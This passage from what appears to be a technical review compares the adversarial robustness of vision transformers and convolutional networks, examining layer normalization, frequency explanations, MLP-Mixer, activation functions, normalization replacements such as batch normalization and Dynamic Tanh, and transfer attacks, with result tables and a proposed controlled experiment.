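| Swin-S | LN | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 |

ViT-S/16 and the ResNet have the same clean accuracy, but the ViT's accuracy under AutoAttack is 35 points higher. LN alone does not explain this lead, because Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S also use LN and have no similar lead. Swin-S did worse than the ResNet, and ConvNeXt-S did better by only 2.7 points, which could be sampling error. Swin-S is the stronger evidence because it normalizes each token separately, as a ViT does. LN could still help or harm the ViT to some degree.

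Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S scored 12 and 14 points above the ResNet under PGD, which alone would have suggested a different conclusion. AutoAttack lowered Swin-S by another 32 points and ConvNeXt-S by 27, compared with 15 for the ResNet and 7 for ViT-S/16. Shao and colleagues conclude that the features borrowed from transformers made ConvNeXt more robust. Their AutoAttack results hardly support this, because VGG16, a much older convolutional network, scored 16.7%. Their certified results, obtained with randomized smoothing, support it better.

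The ViT's lead in robustness is probably not due to a failed attack. With more PGD steps, the loss of ViT-S/16 levelled off well below that of a ResNet-18, and AutoAttack includes an attack that doesn't use gradients.

A robust checkpoint is weak evidence that its architecture is robust. Three of the tested models share the ViT-Base design, with 12 blocks, 87 million weights and the same LN layers, and differ only in how they were trained. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-B kept 20.4%, the original ViT-B/16 kept 39.8%, and a version trained with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly, kept 59.8%. Differences in training alone therefore produced a 39-point gap, larger than the one between ViT-S/16 and the ResNet.

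The results don't fit the idea that extra training data made the original ViTs more robust. The version with sharpness-aware minimization had trained on ImageNet alone. Two convolutional networks that had first trained on 100 million and 940 million images kept only 6.5% and 8.1%.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, also found public ViTs more robust than convolutional networks under several norms. Their study has the same weakness, because the plain ViTs, unlike the convolutional networks, had first been trained on a larger dataset.

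### The high-frequency explanation

Shao and colleagues attribute the ViT's lead to its learning fewer non-robust features. They argue that many of the high-frequency patterns convolutional networks learn are non-robust. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which high frequencies carry fine detail such as edges and texture, and low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness.

To test this, Shao and colleagues split each perturbation by frequency:

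1. Run PGD on the image x as usual to get $x_{\text{PGD}}$.
2. Convert the perturbation into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform (DCT).
3. Multiply by a mask M that keeps only low or only high frequencies.
4. Convert the result back with the inverse transform (IDCT) and add it to the clean image.

$$x_{\text{filtered}} = x + \mathrm{IDCT}\left(M \odot \mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{PGD}} - x)\right)$$

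The results below are accuracies in percent at a radius of 0.01. The hybrid in the second row is a ViT-B/16 that takes its patches from a ResNet-50 rather than the raw image.

| Checkpoint | Clean | Low frequencies only | High frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 55.8 | 33.4 |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0 | 79.0 | 7.3 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 60.0 | 6.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 76.4 | 6.8 |
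| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6 | 59.0 | 3.3 |

High-frequency perturbations did far less damage to the ViT than to the other networks. The best evidence that this explains the ViT's robustness comes from a hybrid model. Putting a ResNet in front of the ViT raised clean accuracy by 8 points, made the model about as sensitive to high frequencies as ConvNeXt, and lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 0.001 from 39.8% to 27.7%. Pictures of the first-layer features also showed clear edges and lines in the ResNets but few in ViT-B/16.

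The low-pass filter keeps 32×32 of the 224×224 frequency components, or 2%, while the high-pass filter keeps 192×192, or 73%, so comparing the last two columns with each other is not very informative. Comparing different models within one column is fairer. The filters are applied only after PGD has finished, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage an attack could do if it optimized within one frequency range from the start. For ConvNeXt-S and MLP-Mixer, the unfiltered results printed beside the filtered ones are identical to the AutoAttack scores, so they can't serve as a PGD baseline.

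Later studies complicate the explanation. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked images, removed their high frequencies and then gradually restored them. When only low frequencies remained, convolutional networks classified attacked and clean images almost equally well, while transformers did 10 to 20 points worse on the attacked ones. This agrees with Shao and colleagues about which frequencies each type of model is sensitive to. But Swin-B behaved like the other transformers in this test, even though it kept only 2.4% accuracy in Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack experiment. Sensitivity to low frequencies therefore doesn't guarantee robustness.

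In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) designed attacks that alter selected frequencies and found that transformers can be more vulnerable to them than convolutional networks.

*Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (Paul and Chen, 2021) reports the opposite pattern for ResNets. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the label, produced perturbations concentrated at low frequencies for a ResNet-50 and spread across almost the whole spectrum for ViT-B/16. DeepFool and PGD build their perturbations differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Either way, the frequency content of an attack is a poor guide to a network's robustness unless the same attack is used on each network.

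### MLP-Mixer, a network without attention

MLP-Mixer has patches, residual paths and LN but no attention, so it helps separate the effect of attention from the rest of the transformer design. In *Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues used 20-step PGD on 1,000 images to compare MLP-Mixer with ViTs and ResNets. The table gives accuracy in percent, converted from their attack success rates, and the ℓ∞ radius in grey levels.

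| Network | Clean | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 90.7 | 77.4 | 36.4 | 13.5 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 86.2 | 70.5 | 36.6 | 18.0 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 80.0 | 58.9 | 32.7 | 19.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.0 | 64.2 | 13.7 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 83.7 | 53.9 | 10.0 | 2.2 |

Benz and colleagues place MLP-Mixer between vision transformers and convolutional networks in overall robustness, except at the smallest radius, where the Mixers were about as vulnerable as the ResNets. Low clean accuracy explains this for Mixer-L, which kept 74% of its originally correct predictions at a radius of 0.1 levels, compared with 69% for ResNet-50. At 0.5 levels, both Mixers did better than ViT-B/16.

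The Mixer's advantage is smaller under ℓ2. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 0.375 to fool Mixer-B and 0.371 to fool ResNet-50, compared with 0.468 for ViT-B. An attack that uses only the predicted labels needed 1.97 for Mixer-B, 1.74 for ResNet-50 and 3.98 for ViT-B, although this test covered just 100 images.

Attention thus seems unnecessary for outperforming ResNets under ℓ∞ perturbations, but it may contribute to the ViT's lead under ℓ2. The difference between ViT and Mixer could also come from training, since only the ViTs were pretrained on a larger dataset.

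MLP-Mixer's results also count against the high-frequency explanation. When Benz and colleagues removed high or low frequencies from clean images, the Mixers lost accuracy in a pattern more like the convolutional networks' than the ViTs'. When Shao and colleagues filtered their attack to leave only high-frequency perturbations, MLP-Mixer and ConvNeXt-S had nearly the same accuracy. Yet MLP-Mixer kept more than twice as much accuracy as ConvNeXt-S under AutoAttack.

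Benz and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are also fragile because they recognize a pattern wherever it appears. They trained three small networks to distinguish two images, one with a vertical stripe in the middle and one with a horizontal stripe. The attack on the convolutional network drew stripes all over the image and required an ℓ2 change of 12.6, compared with 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT. The explanation is plausible, since an attacker who can place a pattern anywhere has more ways to add evidence for the wrong class. But the experiment used only one training image per class, so it can't show how much this matters in a real classifier.

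### DeiT-S and ResNet-50 at matched size

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that earlier studies had compared small convolutional networks with much larger transformers and had trained the two types differently. They instead compared DeiT-S, which has 22 million weights, with ResNet-50, which has 25 million. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, and the models reached clean accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%.

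At a radius of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. This lead is much smaller than the 17 points between the public checkpoints of DeiT-S and the ResNet in the study by Shao and colleagues. The 4.3-point gap is too large to be sampling error on 50,000 validation images, but differences in training could explain it. ResNet-50 was trained with the SGD optimizer and no strong augmentation, while DeiT-S was trained with AdamW and three strong augmentations (RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix), which distort, blend or cut and paste the training images.

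At 4/255, both networks scored 0%, so Bai and colleagues adversarially trained them at that radius, using a one-step attack to save time. This worked for ResNet-50 but not for DeiT-S, which reached only about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. They traced the failure to the strong augmentations, which together with the attack made the training images too hard to learn from. They fixed this by raising the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, for example by increasing RandAugment's distortion level from 1 to 9. With this warm-up, DeiT-S reached about 44%.

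They then tried to give both networks the same recipe, and found none that suited both:

- DeiT-S with the ResNet recipe trained stably, but it lost 6.6 points of clean accuracy and 8.4 points under 100-step PGD.
- ResNet-50 with AdamW collapsed during adversarial training.
- ResNet-50 with the strong augmentations trained very unstably and sometimes collapsed.

These failures show why "the same training" is hard to define for two architectures. A recipe that suits one can ruin the other.

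### Replacing ReLU with GELU

One transformer component did help ResNet-50 under adversarial training, the activation function. ReLU and GELU are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad \mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The two functions look alike, but ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GELU's slope changes smoothly. If an input moves from −0.1 to 0.1, ReLU's slope goes from 0 to 1 and GELU's only from 0.42 to 0.58. Adversarial training depends on gradients both to find the attack and to update the weights. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which ReLU's abrupt changes weakened adversarial training and smooth activations improved it.

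The table shows their results after adversarial training, in percent, at a radius of 4/255.

| Network | Activation | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8 | 38.7 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4 | 44.0 | 40.3 | 35.5 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5 | 44.0 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

Replacing ReLU raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack by 9 points and closed the gap to DeiT-S. If the ResNet had kept ReLU, researchers could easily have attributed those 9 points to attention or layer normalization.

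ResNet-50 uses BN and DeiT-S uses LN, so BN did not stop a network from matching this ViT under adversarial training. It doesn't follow that BN and LN are equally good. If the effects of the remaining differences simply add up, the result says only that

$$\Delta_{\text{normalization}} + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\text{stem}} + \Delta_{\text{training}} \approx 0$$

For example, LN could lower DeiT-S's robust accuracy by five points while attention raises it by the same amount. The match also comes from a single pair of networks. It does not cover standard training, where the harm from BN is clearest and where Bai and colleagues did not test a ResNet with GELU.

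*In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of transformer failures, describes the two networks as having matched training settings. This overstates how well the comparison was controlled, because the networks were matched on size, data and epochs but not on optimizer or augmentation. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* adds that such comparisons measure performance without analysing what attention does during adversarial training.

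A small experiment by Shao and colleagues agrees with the result for GELU. After 20 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a ViT had 47.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 48.4% for a large WideResNet and 44.4% for a ResNet-18. Even with the advantage of pretraining, the ViT did not beat the WideResNet.

### Forty-nine architectures with one recipe

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, gave 49 architectures almost identical standard training on ImageNet, with 100 epochs and the same simple augmentation. They switched the optimizer to AdamW for transformers and MLP-Mixers because these fail to train with SGD. The five most robust models under AutoAttack were all transformers, including ViT-B/32, DeiT-B and ViT-B/16. Swin again behaved more like a convolutional network, which Tang and colleagues attribute to its local windows and its layered structure of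 feature maps.

The shared training recipe put the transformers at a disadvantage on clean images, where ViT-B/16 reached only 66.7% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for ResNet-50. With a recipe designed for ViTs, ViT-B/16's clean accuracy rose to 75.1%, but its robustness against the worst of several weak attacks fell from 22.3% to 18.7%. Some of the transformers' lead in robustness may therefore come from a recipe that lowers their clean accuracy but makes them more robust.

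The optimizer also affects robustness. AdamW made ordinary ResNets less robust in most tests, but it nearly doubled the accuracy of a MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network, under PGD attack (from 11.4% to 21.6%).

Even when the models stayed the same, their ranking depended on the attack. ViTs did better than ResNets under AutoAttack and worse under the one-step FGSM. Under PGD, DeiT did better than ResNeXt, a variant of ResNet, at a perturbation size of half a grey level and worse at two grey levels.

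### Attacks under norms not used in training

The choice of attack norm can also reverse the ranking. *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, all with AdamW and the same augmentation. It then tested them against ℓ∞ attacks, ℓ2 attacks with a radius of 1.5 and ℓ1 attacks with a radius of 40. The last column below counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

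| Network | Type | Clean | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ1, PGD | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 33.5 |
| CoAtNet | Hybrid | 77.7 | 39.9 | 33.8 | 42.3 | 32.2 |
| ViT | Transformer | 78.8 | 38.0 | 30.9 | 39.3 | 29.2 |
| VGG | Convolutional | 84.3 | 41.7 | 26.8 | 31.5 | 25.3 |
| Swin | Transformer | 80.4 | 41.3 | 26.6 | 30.5 | 25.0 |
| ResNet | Convolutional | 87.9 | 45.4 | 17.5 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
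| CvT | Hybrid | 73.8 | 33.7 | 12.8 | 9.3 | 8.8 |

The ResNet was 7 points ahead of the ViT under ℓ∞ and 23 points behind under ℓ1. Liu and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks overfit to the attack they train on. Transformers didn't always do better, though. VGG did slightly better than Swin against all attacks together, and CvT, which combines attention with convolutions, came last. The ℓ2 and ℓ1 results come from PGD alone, so AutoAttack might lower them.

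Patch size accounts for much of the pattern. Liu and colleagues retrained PVTv2, a transformer whose feature maps shrink from stage to stage, with smaller patches:

| Patch width in pixels | Clean | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ1, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76.0 | 38.2 | 35.8 | 46.1 |
| 2 | 83.8 | 44.0 | 32.5 | 39.6 |
| 1 | 87.5 | 46.6 | 23.5 | 24.8 |

With one-pixel patches, the transformer resembled the ResNet. It had high clean accuracy and the best result under ℓ∞, but it lost 21 points under ℓ1. The type of normalization stayed the same throughout. A ViT also lost 12 points under ℓ1 when its patches shrank from 8 pixels to 2. Anyone comparing normalization layers across architectures should therefore match the patch size or stem first.

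Replacing attention had a smaller effect. CoAtNet has several stages that can use either attention or convolution. A version with attention in three stages kept 30.3% against all attacks together, and a version with only convolutions kept 27.6%. That is still nearly twice the ResNet's 14.3%, so most of the difference between CoAtNet and the ResNet must come from something other than attention.

Liu and colleagues explain the transformers' results by sparse weights, meaning that most weights are close to zero. For a linear classifier, the bound they use on the gap between training and test performance under attack contains the extra term

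$$\frac{\epsilon\,\Theta\, d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Θ is a limit on the ℓp norm of the weights, d is the number of input values and n is the number of training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor $d^{1-1/p}$ is about 55 for p = 2 but 1 for p = 1. A limit on the ℓ1 norm, which favours sparse weights, therefore removes the dependence on image size.

PVTv2 and CoAtNet had sparser weights than the ResNets. But when Liu and colleagues used an ℓ1 penalty to make a ResNet's weights sparser, its robustness rose by only about 2 points, while the gap to some transformers was 10 to 20. On ImageNet, a ViT and a ResNet had similar shares of near-zero weights (95% and 92%), yet the ViT was still more robust against all attacks together (24.8% versus 20.1%). Sparsity may contribute to robustness, but it looks more like a by-product of these architectures than the main cause.

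### Pretrained networks with tuned recipes

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tunes the training settings separately for each network. The researchers fine-tuned 40 pretrained models, with 5 to 90 million weights, on six small datasets using adversarial training against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. They used either the usual loss or TRADES, which combines the loss on clean images with a penalty for predictions that change under attack. They tested the models on clean images, on images with common corruptions, and against AutoAttack under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1.

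A convolutional network came first on each of the six datasets. The best model overall was ConvNeXt-Base trained with TRADES, with an average accuracy of 66% over all datasets and tests. CoAtNet hybrids took second and third place. Among models of 25 to 30 million weights, versions of ConvNeXt-Tiny took the first three places, ahead of ResNet-50, DeiT-S, ViT-S and Swin-T.

This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who found convolutional networks weak under unseen norms. But they trained older convolutional designs, such as ResNet and VGG, from scratch on CIFAR-10 and did not test ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt uses LN and GELU, so its success shows that a network with LN can be among the most robust after adversarial fine-tuning, with or without attention. LN may not be the reason, since ConvNeXt also differs from ResNet-50 in its filters, stem and activation.

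The ranking applies to full fine-tuning for 50 epochs. When fine-tuning lasted only 5 epochs or was limited to the final classifier, models that had been adversarially trained beforehand ranked highest. Each model had the same computing budget for tuning, so slower-training models got fewer attempts to find good settings. The researchers expect that attention-based models may do better at sizes beyond the 90 million weights they tested.

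## Changing the normalization layer inside a vision transformer

To test directly whether layer normalization (LN) makes a vision transformer (ViT) easier to fool, researchers can train the same transformer with another normalization layer and attack both versions. Researchers have replaced LN many times, but mostly to improve speed or clean accuracy. No adversarial test of a ViT with batch normalization (BN) or Dynamic Tanh in place of LN appears to have been published. Existing studies show which replacements train well enough for a fair test, and some measured resistance to image corruption or the memorization of wrong labels.

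### Batch normalization

Simply replacing every LN layer with BN makes training unstable. Yao and colleagues tried this on Swin-T, a small Swin transformer, with all other settings unchanged, and training crashed suddenly and at irregular points.

To find the cause, they tracked the mean and variance of the features from block to block. Each block adds its output to the residual path, so the features grow with depth. Their means grew much larger with BN than with LN. Most of the growth came from the MLPs, which have no normalization between their two linear layers. Adding a BN layer there made training stable. The table gives clean accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

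| Network | LN | BN, with the extra layer |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 79.8 | 78.8 |
| Swin-T | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Swin-B | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Swin-T, deeper and narrower | 81.1 | 81.4 |

DeiT-S scored a full point lower with BN, while Swin's score changed little. Yao and colleagues suspect this is because DeiT lacks useful built-in assumptions about images. The class token, which DeiT has and Swin doesn't, could also play a part. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that the LN before attention makes the class token much less similar to the patch tokens. LN computes separate statistics for each token, while BN applies the same stored statistics to class and patch tokens, which may suit the class token poorly.

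The networks in the two columns also differ in stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training. Yao and colleagues used less of it for the BN networks. At the LN network's rate, Swin-T with BN reached 80.6% instead of 80.9%.

A trained BN layer can disappear from a ViT, as it can from a convolutional network. In a ViT it merges into the linear layer that follows it, which has weights W and bias b:

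$$W' = W\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\right), \qquad b' = W\left(\beta - \frac{\gamma\mu}{\sigma}\right) + b$$

Yao and colleagues replaced layer normalization (LN) with batch normalization (BN) in vision transformers to make them faster, and gained about 20% in speed. The replacement also matters for robustness because it changes both how the network trains and how it processes an attacked image. At test time, LN still normalizes the image using statistics computed from that image, while BN only applies fixed statistics from training.

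### Dynamic Tanh and other fixed functions

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a ViT-Base without normalization by replacing each LN with a function that acts on every entry separately. Training failed with a linear function, but clipping its output to a fixed range fixed this. The network then reached 82.0% to 82.2% clean accuracy, compared with 82.3% for LN.

 

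A ViT thus seems to need something that keeps large values in check. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, chose their replacement by plotting what LN does in a trained ViT-Base. Within one token, LN's output rises in a straight line with its input, and the line is steeper for tokens whose entries vary less. Plotted together, the tokens of the deeper layers form an S-shaped curve. About 99% of the values lie in its nearly straight middle, while LN strongly compresses a few extreme ones. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) imitates this curve without computing any statistics:

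$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

The network learns α, a single number per layer that starts at 0.5. With the training settings designed for LN, ViT-Base reached 82.5% clean accuracy with DyT and 82.3% with LN, and ViT-Large reached 83.6% with DyT and 83.1% with LN. Chen and colleagues later raised ViT-Base's clean accuracy to 82.8% with a similar function, Derf.

DyT would nevertheless be useful in a robustness test, because it removes LN's variable gain. Its slope is

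$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \gamma\alpha\left(1-\tanh^2(\alpha x)\right)$$

which never exceeds γα in size. For the token (0, 0, 0.02, 0.02), LN has a gain of about 100, while DyT with γ = 1 and α = 0.5 has a gain of about 0.5.

The flat ends of the curve may also cause PGD to miss adversarial examples, because the slope at x = 10 is only about 0.0001 and hardly any gradient gets through. The function arcsinh(αx) flattens far more slowly and has a slope of about 0.1 at the same point. Chen and colleagues trained a ViT-Base with it to 82.2%, so it could serve as a second version without normalization.

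Both functions have some similarity to LN. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm, the variant of LN without mean subtraction. If ViTs with LN and ViTs with DyT turned out to be equally vulnerable to adversarial attacks, the reason could be that both layers compress large values.

### RMSNorm and the placement of LN

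RMSNorm is the smallest of these changes. *IBNorm* reports that a new layer outperforms LN, RMSNorm and BN, and uses information theory to argue that this layer should also favour robust representations. But the gains it highlights for ViTs are in clean accuracy on ImageNet.

Developers can also keep LN and move it. The standard ViT normalizes the input of each sublayer (Pre-LN), while the original transformer normalized the sum after each sublayer (Post-LN). For attention, Post-LN computes

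$$x' = \mathrm{LN}(x + \mathrm{MSA}(x))$$

The placement of normalization layers could affect robustness even if their type stays the same. With Pre-LN, the residual path is not normalized and its features grow with depth, so later LN layers divide by a larger σ and have a smaller gain, unless γ grows too. With Post-LN, a perturbation on the residual path passes through an LN layer after every sublayer.

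The available results on where to place normalization concern clean accuracy and token clustering, not adversarial robustness. In a short training run by Yao and colleagues, Swin-T reached 78.3% clean accuracy with LN at the start of each residual branch, 78.2% with LN at the end and 79.1% with both. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) models tokens as particles moving on a sphere, with normalization controlling their speed. Its theory describes how tokens cluster and favours normalizing both before and after each sublayer.

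### Contrast changes and the patch embedding

The best evidence that an LN layer can make a ViT more robust concerns image corruption. In *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned ViTs, Swins and convolutional networks on photographs of cars and dogs, using the same settings. The ViTs were at least as robust to most corruptions as the convolutional networks, but lost far more accuracy when the contrast increased. Neither Swin nor a ViT that took its patches from a ResNet had this weakness, so Kim and colleagues looked for the cause in the patch embedding.

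A ViT adds a learned position vector E to each patch embedding X before the first LN. Swin, as they describe it, has an additional LN before this step:

$$z_{\text{ViT}} = \mathrm{LN}(X+E), \qquad z_{\text{Swin}} = \mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{LN}(X)+E)$$

If higher contrast makes X four times as large while E stays the same, the position information shrinks to a quarter of its former size relative to the image content. The additional LN prevents this because LN(4X) = LN(X). After Kim and colleagues added it to the ViT and fine-tuned again, the ViT handled contrast changes about as well as Swin and the convolutional networks.

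The argument holds exactly only when X is multiplied by a constant. A real contrast change also shifts pixel values and clips the brightest and darkest ones, which LN does not fully undo. Training also matters, since DeiT has the same architecture as a ViT but was less sensitive to contrast. *Dual PatchNorm* (2023) found that LN layers both before and after the patch embedding consistently improved classification, so the change need not reduce clean accuracy.

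The same layer could make adversarial attacks easier. Suppose a faint patch has an embedding with a standard deviation of 0.1, while its position vector has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to it. With γ = 1, the ordinary ViT barely changes the size of a perturbation to this patch. The additional LN multiplies the perturbation by 10 and the next LN divides it by about 1.4, so it grows about sevenfold. Kim and colleagues tested corruptions rather than attacks, so whether this happens in practice is an open question.

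### A "feature normalization" defence

Nejati Manzari, Kashiani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Transformer with Locality Inductive Bias and Feature Normalization*, did test their transformer under attack, but they left its LN layers alone. They added small convolutions to the MLPs so that neighbouring patches exchange information. Their "feature normalization" is a form of data augmentation called MoEx. It gives the features of image A the mean and standard deviation of image B:

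$$Z_A^{(B)} = \sigma_B\,\frac{Z_A-\mu_A}{\sigma_A} + \mu_B$$

The training loss then uses both images' labels with fixed weights. On traffic signs, the tiny version of the model, trained with MoEx, kept 55.4% accuracy under PGD. The paper reports large gains over other transformers.

These gains are weak evidence about the effect of normalization layers. The PGD attack took only five steps, which can make a network look more robust than it is. The competing transformers were also pretrained on ImageNet, while the new model was trained from scratch.

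### Memorizing wrong labels

A third kind of evidence concerns what LN helps a network learn. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* describes an experiment that trained ViTs with and without LN after some training images were given wrong labels. Since a wrong label has no connection to the image, a network can reproduce it reliably only by memorizing it. The table shows the percent accuracy on these wrong labels.

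| Dataset | LN, 1% wrong | No LN, 1% wrong | LN, 5% wrong | No LN, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 5.5 | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 99.3 | 5.5 | 99.5 | 15.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 25.9 | 99.9 | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 49.4 | 99.9 | 46.6 |

The differences are huge, but the study gives no clean accuracy for these ViTs. The linear replacement's failure in Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the versions without LN may have trained badly. The results with Derf are a clearer hint, because networks with Derf fitted their training data less closely than normalized ones and still did better on test data. Poor training therefore cannot explain the looser fit.

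Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, removed LN's learned scale and shift but kept the normalization, and trained the models on data with 1% wrong labels. In the Post-LN models, all of which were language models, memorization fell and test accuracy held steady. In the Pre-LN models, which included three ViTs, test accuracy fell and the models still memorized many wrong labels. The learned scale and shift are therefore unlikely to explain why ViTs with LN memorize so much.

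A network can memorize a few wrong labels and still keep most test images far from its decision boundary, so memorization does not imply adversarial vulnerability. The memorization result makes it more plausible that LN resembles other normalization layers in what it helps a network learn, but testing whether robustness suffers requires an adversarial attack.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

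A direct test would train four versions of one ViT architecture: one each with LN, RMSNorm and BN, and one with DyT or arcsinh instead of normalization. Using both standard and adversarial training, with five random seeds for each combination, would produce 40 networks.

A ViT of DeiT-S size, trained only on ImageNet, would be a practical choice. Everything else should stay fixed, including the stem, patch size, preprocessing constants and augmentation. Shao and colleagues found that even the proportion of transformer blocks in a mixed network affects robustness. Two details need special care:

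- BN needs an extra layer inside the MLP, so every version should have its own kind of layer there. An ordinary ViT with LN can serve as an additional reference.
- Averaging the patch tokens before the classifier, instead of using a class token, avoids a possible disadvantage for BN.

Researchers should train each version of the network once with shared settings and once with its own best settings. To match clean accuracy, they can save checkpoints during training and compare those with nearly equal accuracy. These checkpoints may have had different amounts of training, so researchers should also report results for the final networks.

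If robust accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation s, the difference between two versions with n seeds each has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE} = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With s = 1 point and n = 5, this is about 0.6 points, so an effect of 5 to 20 points, like that seen when researchers removed BN from convolutional networks, would be easy to detect. However, Yao and colleagues needed about 50 hours on eight V100 processors to train one network of this size, so the 20 networks with standard training alone would take about 1,000 hours on the same hardware.

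AutoAttack should run on the same images for every network. Suitable ℓ∞ radii are 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255 after standard training, and 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 after adversarial training. For DyT, it is especially important to check whether Square Attack finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attacks miss.

The researchers should also measure the margin m and its gradient together, since rescaling a network's scores changes both without making it more robust. For small ℓ∞ attacks, the estimated distance to the decision boundary uses the ℓ1 norm of the gradient:

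$$r_\infty(x) \approx \frac{m(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x m(x)\rVert_1}$$

Another useful version of the ViT would treat LN's mean and standard deviation as constants when computing gradients during training. *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that the derivatives of the mean and variance contribute more to LN's success than normalizing the features does. A ViT trained without those derivatives would still apply LN to every attacked image. If it were more robust than an ordinary ViT at the same clean accuracy, LN's effect on training would be the likely cause of the difference.

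### What each explanation predicts

The explanations proposed for convolutional networks predict different results after standard training:

| Explanation | Least robust versions | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated running statistics | BN | Batch statistics restore robustness, even against an adapted attack |
| Gradients that grow with depth | BN | The loss increases in deeper ViTs |
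| Equal margins | BN | Training images get more equal scores with BN |
| Non-robust features | BN, LN and RMSNorm | Gradients change direction faster than without normalization |
| LN's variable gain | LN and RMSNorm | Successful attacks work through tokens with a small σ |
| Other parts of the transformer | No clear difference | Changing the stem or training recipe matters more |

The version without normalization should be the most robust if Benz and colleagues are right about non-robust features, but only about as robust as the LN version if Awais and colleagues are right about running statistics. Several explanations could hold at once. If BN did worst and LN second worst, for example, that would suggest that normalization in general reduces robustness and that BN reduces it further.

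LN and RMSNorm should score almost the same under every explanation in the table. A clear gap would suggest that mean subtraction affects robustness, perhaps because attacks shift all the entries of a token together.

The adversarially trained networks are for deciding which normalization layer to use in a robust ViT. Under adversarial training, convolutional networks with BN were more robust than those with LN, even though removing BN helped under standard training. If ViTs behave the same way, LN could be harmless under standard training but worse than BN under adversarial training.

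## Transferred and patch attacks on vision transformers

In a transferred attack, the attacker doesn't have the target model's weights and computes the perturbation on a surrogate model. A patch attack changes only a small area of the image, but can change it completely. Vision transformers (ViTs) look unusually robust in some tests of both attacks, but most of their advantage disappears when the attacks are stronger and the models being compared are trained more similarly.

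### Why low transfer can look like robustness

A transfer attack may fail because the target is robust or because the perturbation fits the surrogate too closely to work on other models. The failure of a single weak attack isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran many transfer attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 images and an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, four times the usual radius for ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of images that each target model misclassified when the surrogate was a ResNet-50.

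| Attack | VGG16 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 28.1 | 14.5 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 73.6 | 50.1 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 88.3 | 68.4 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 96.3 | 90.6 |

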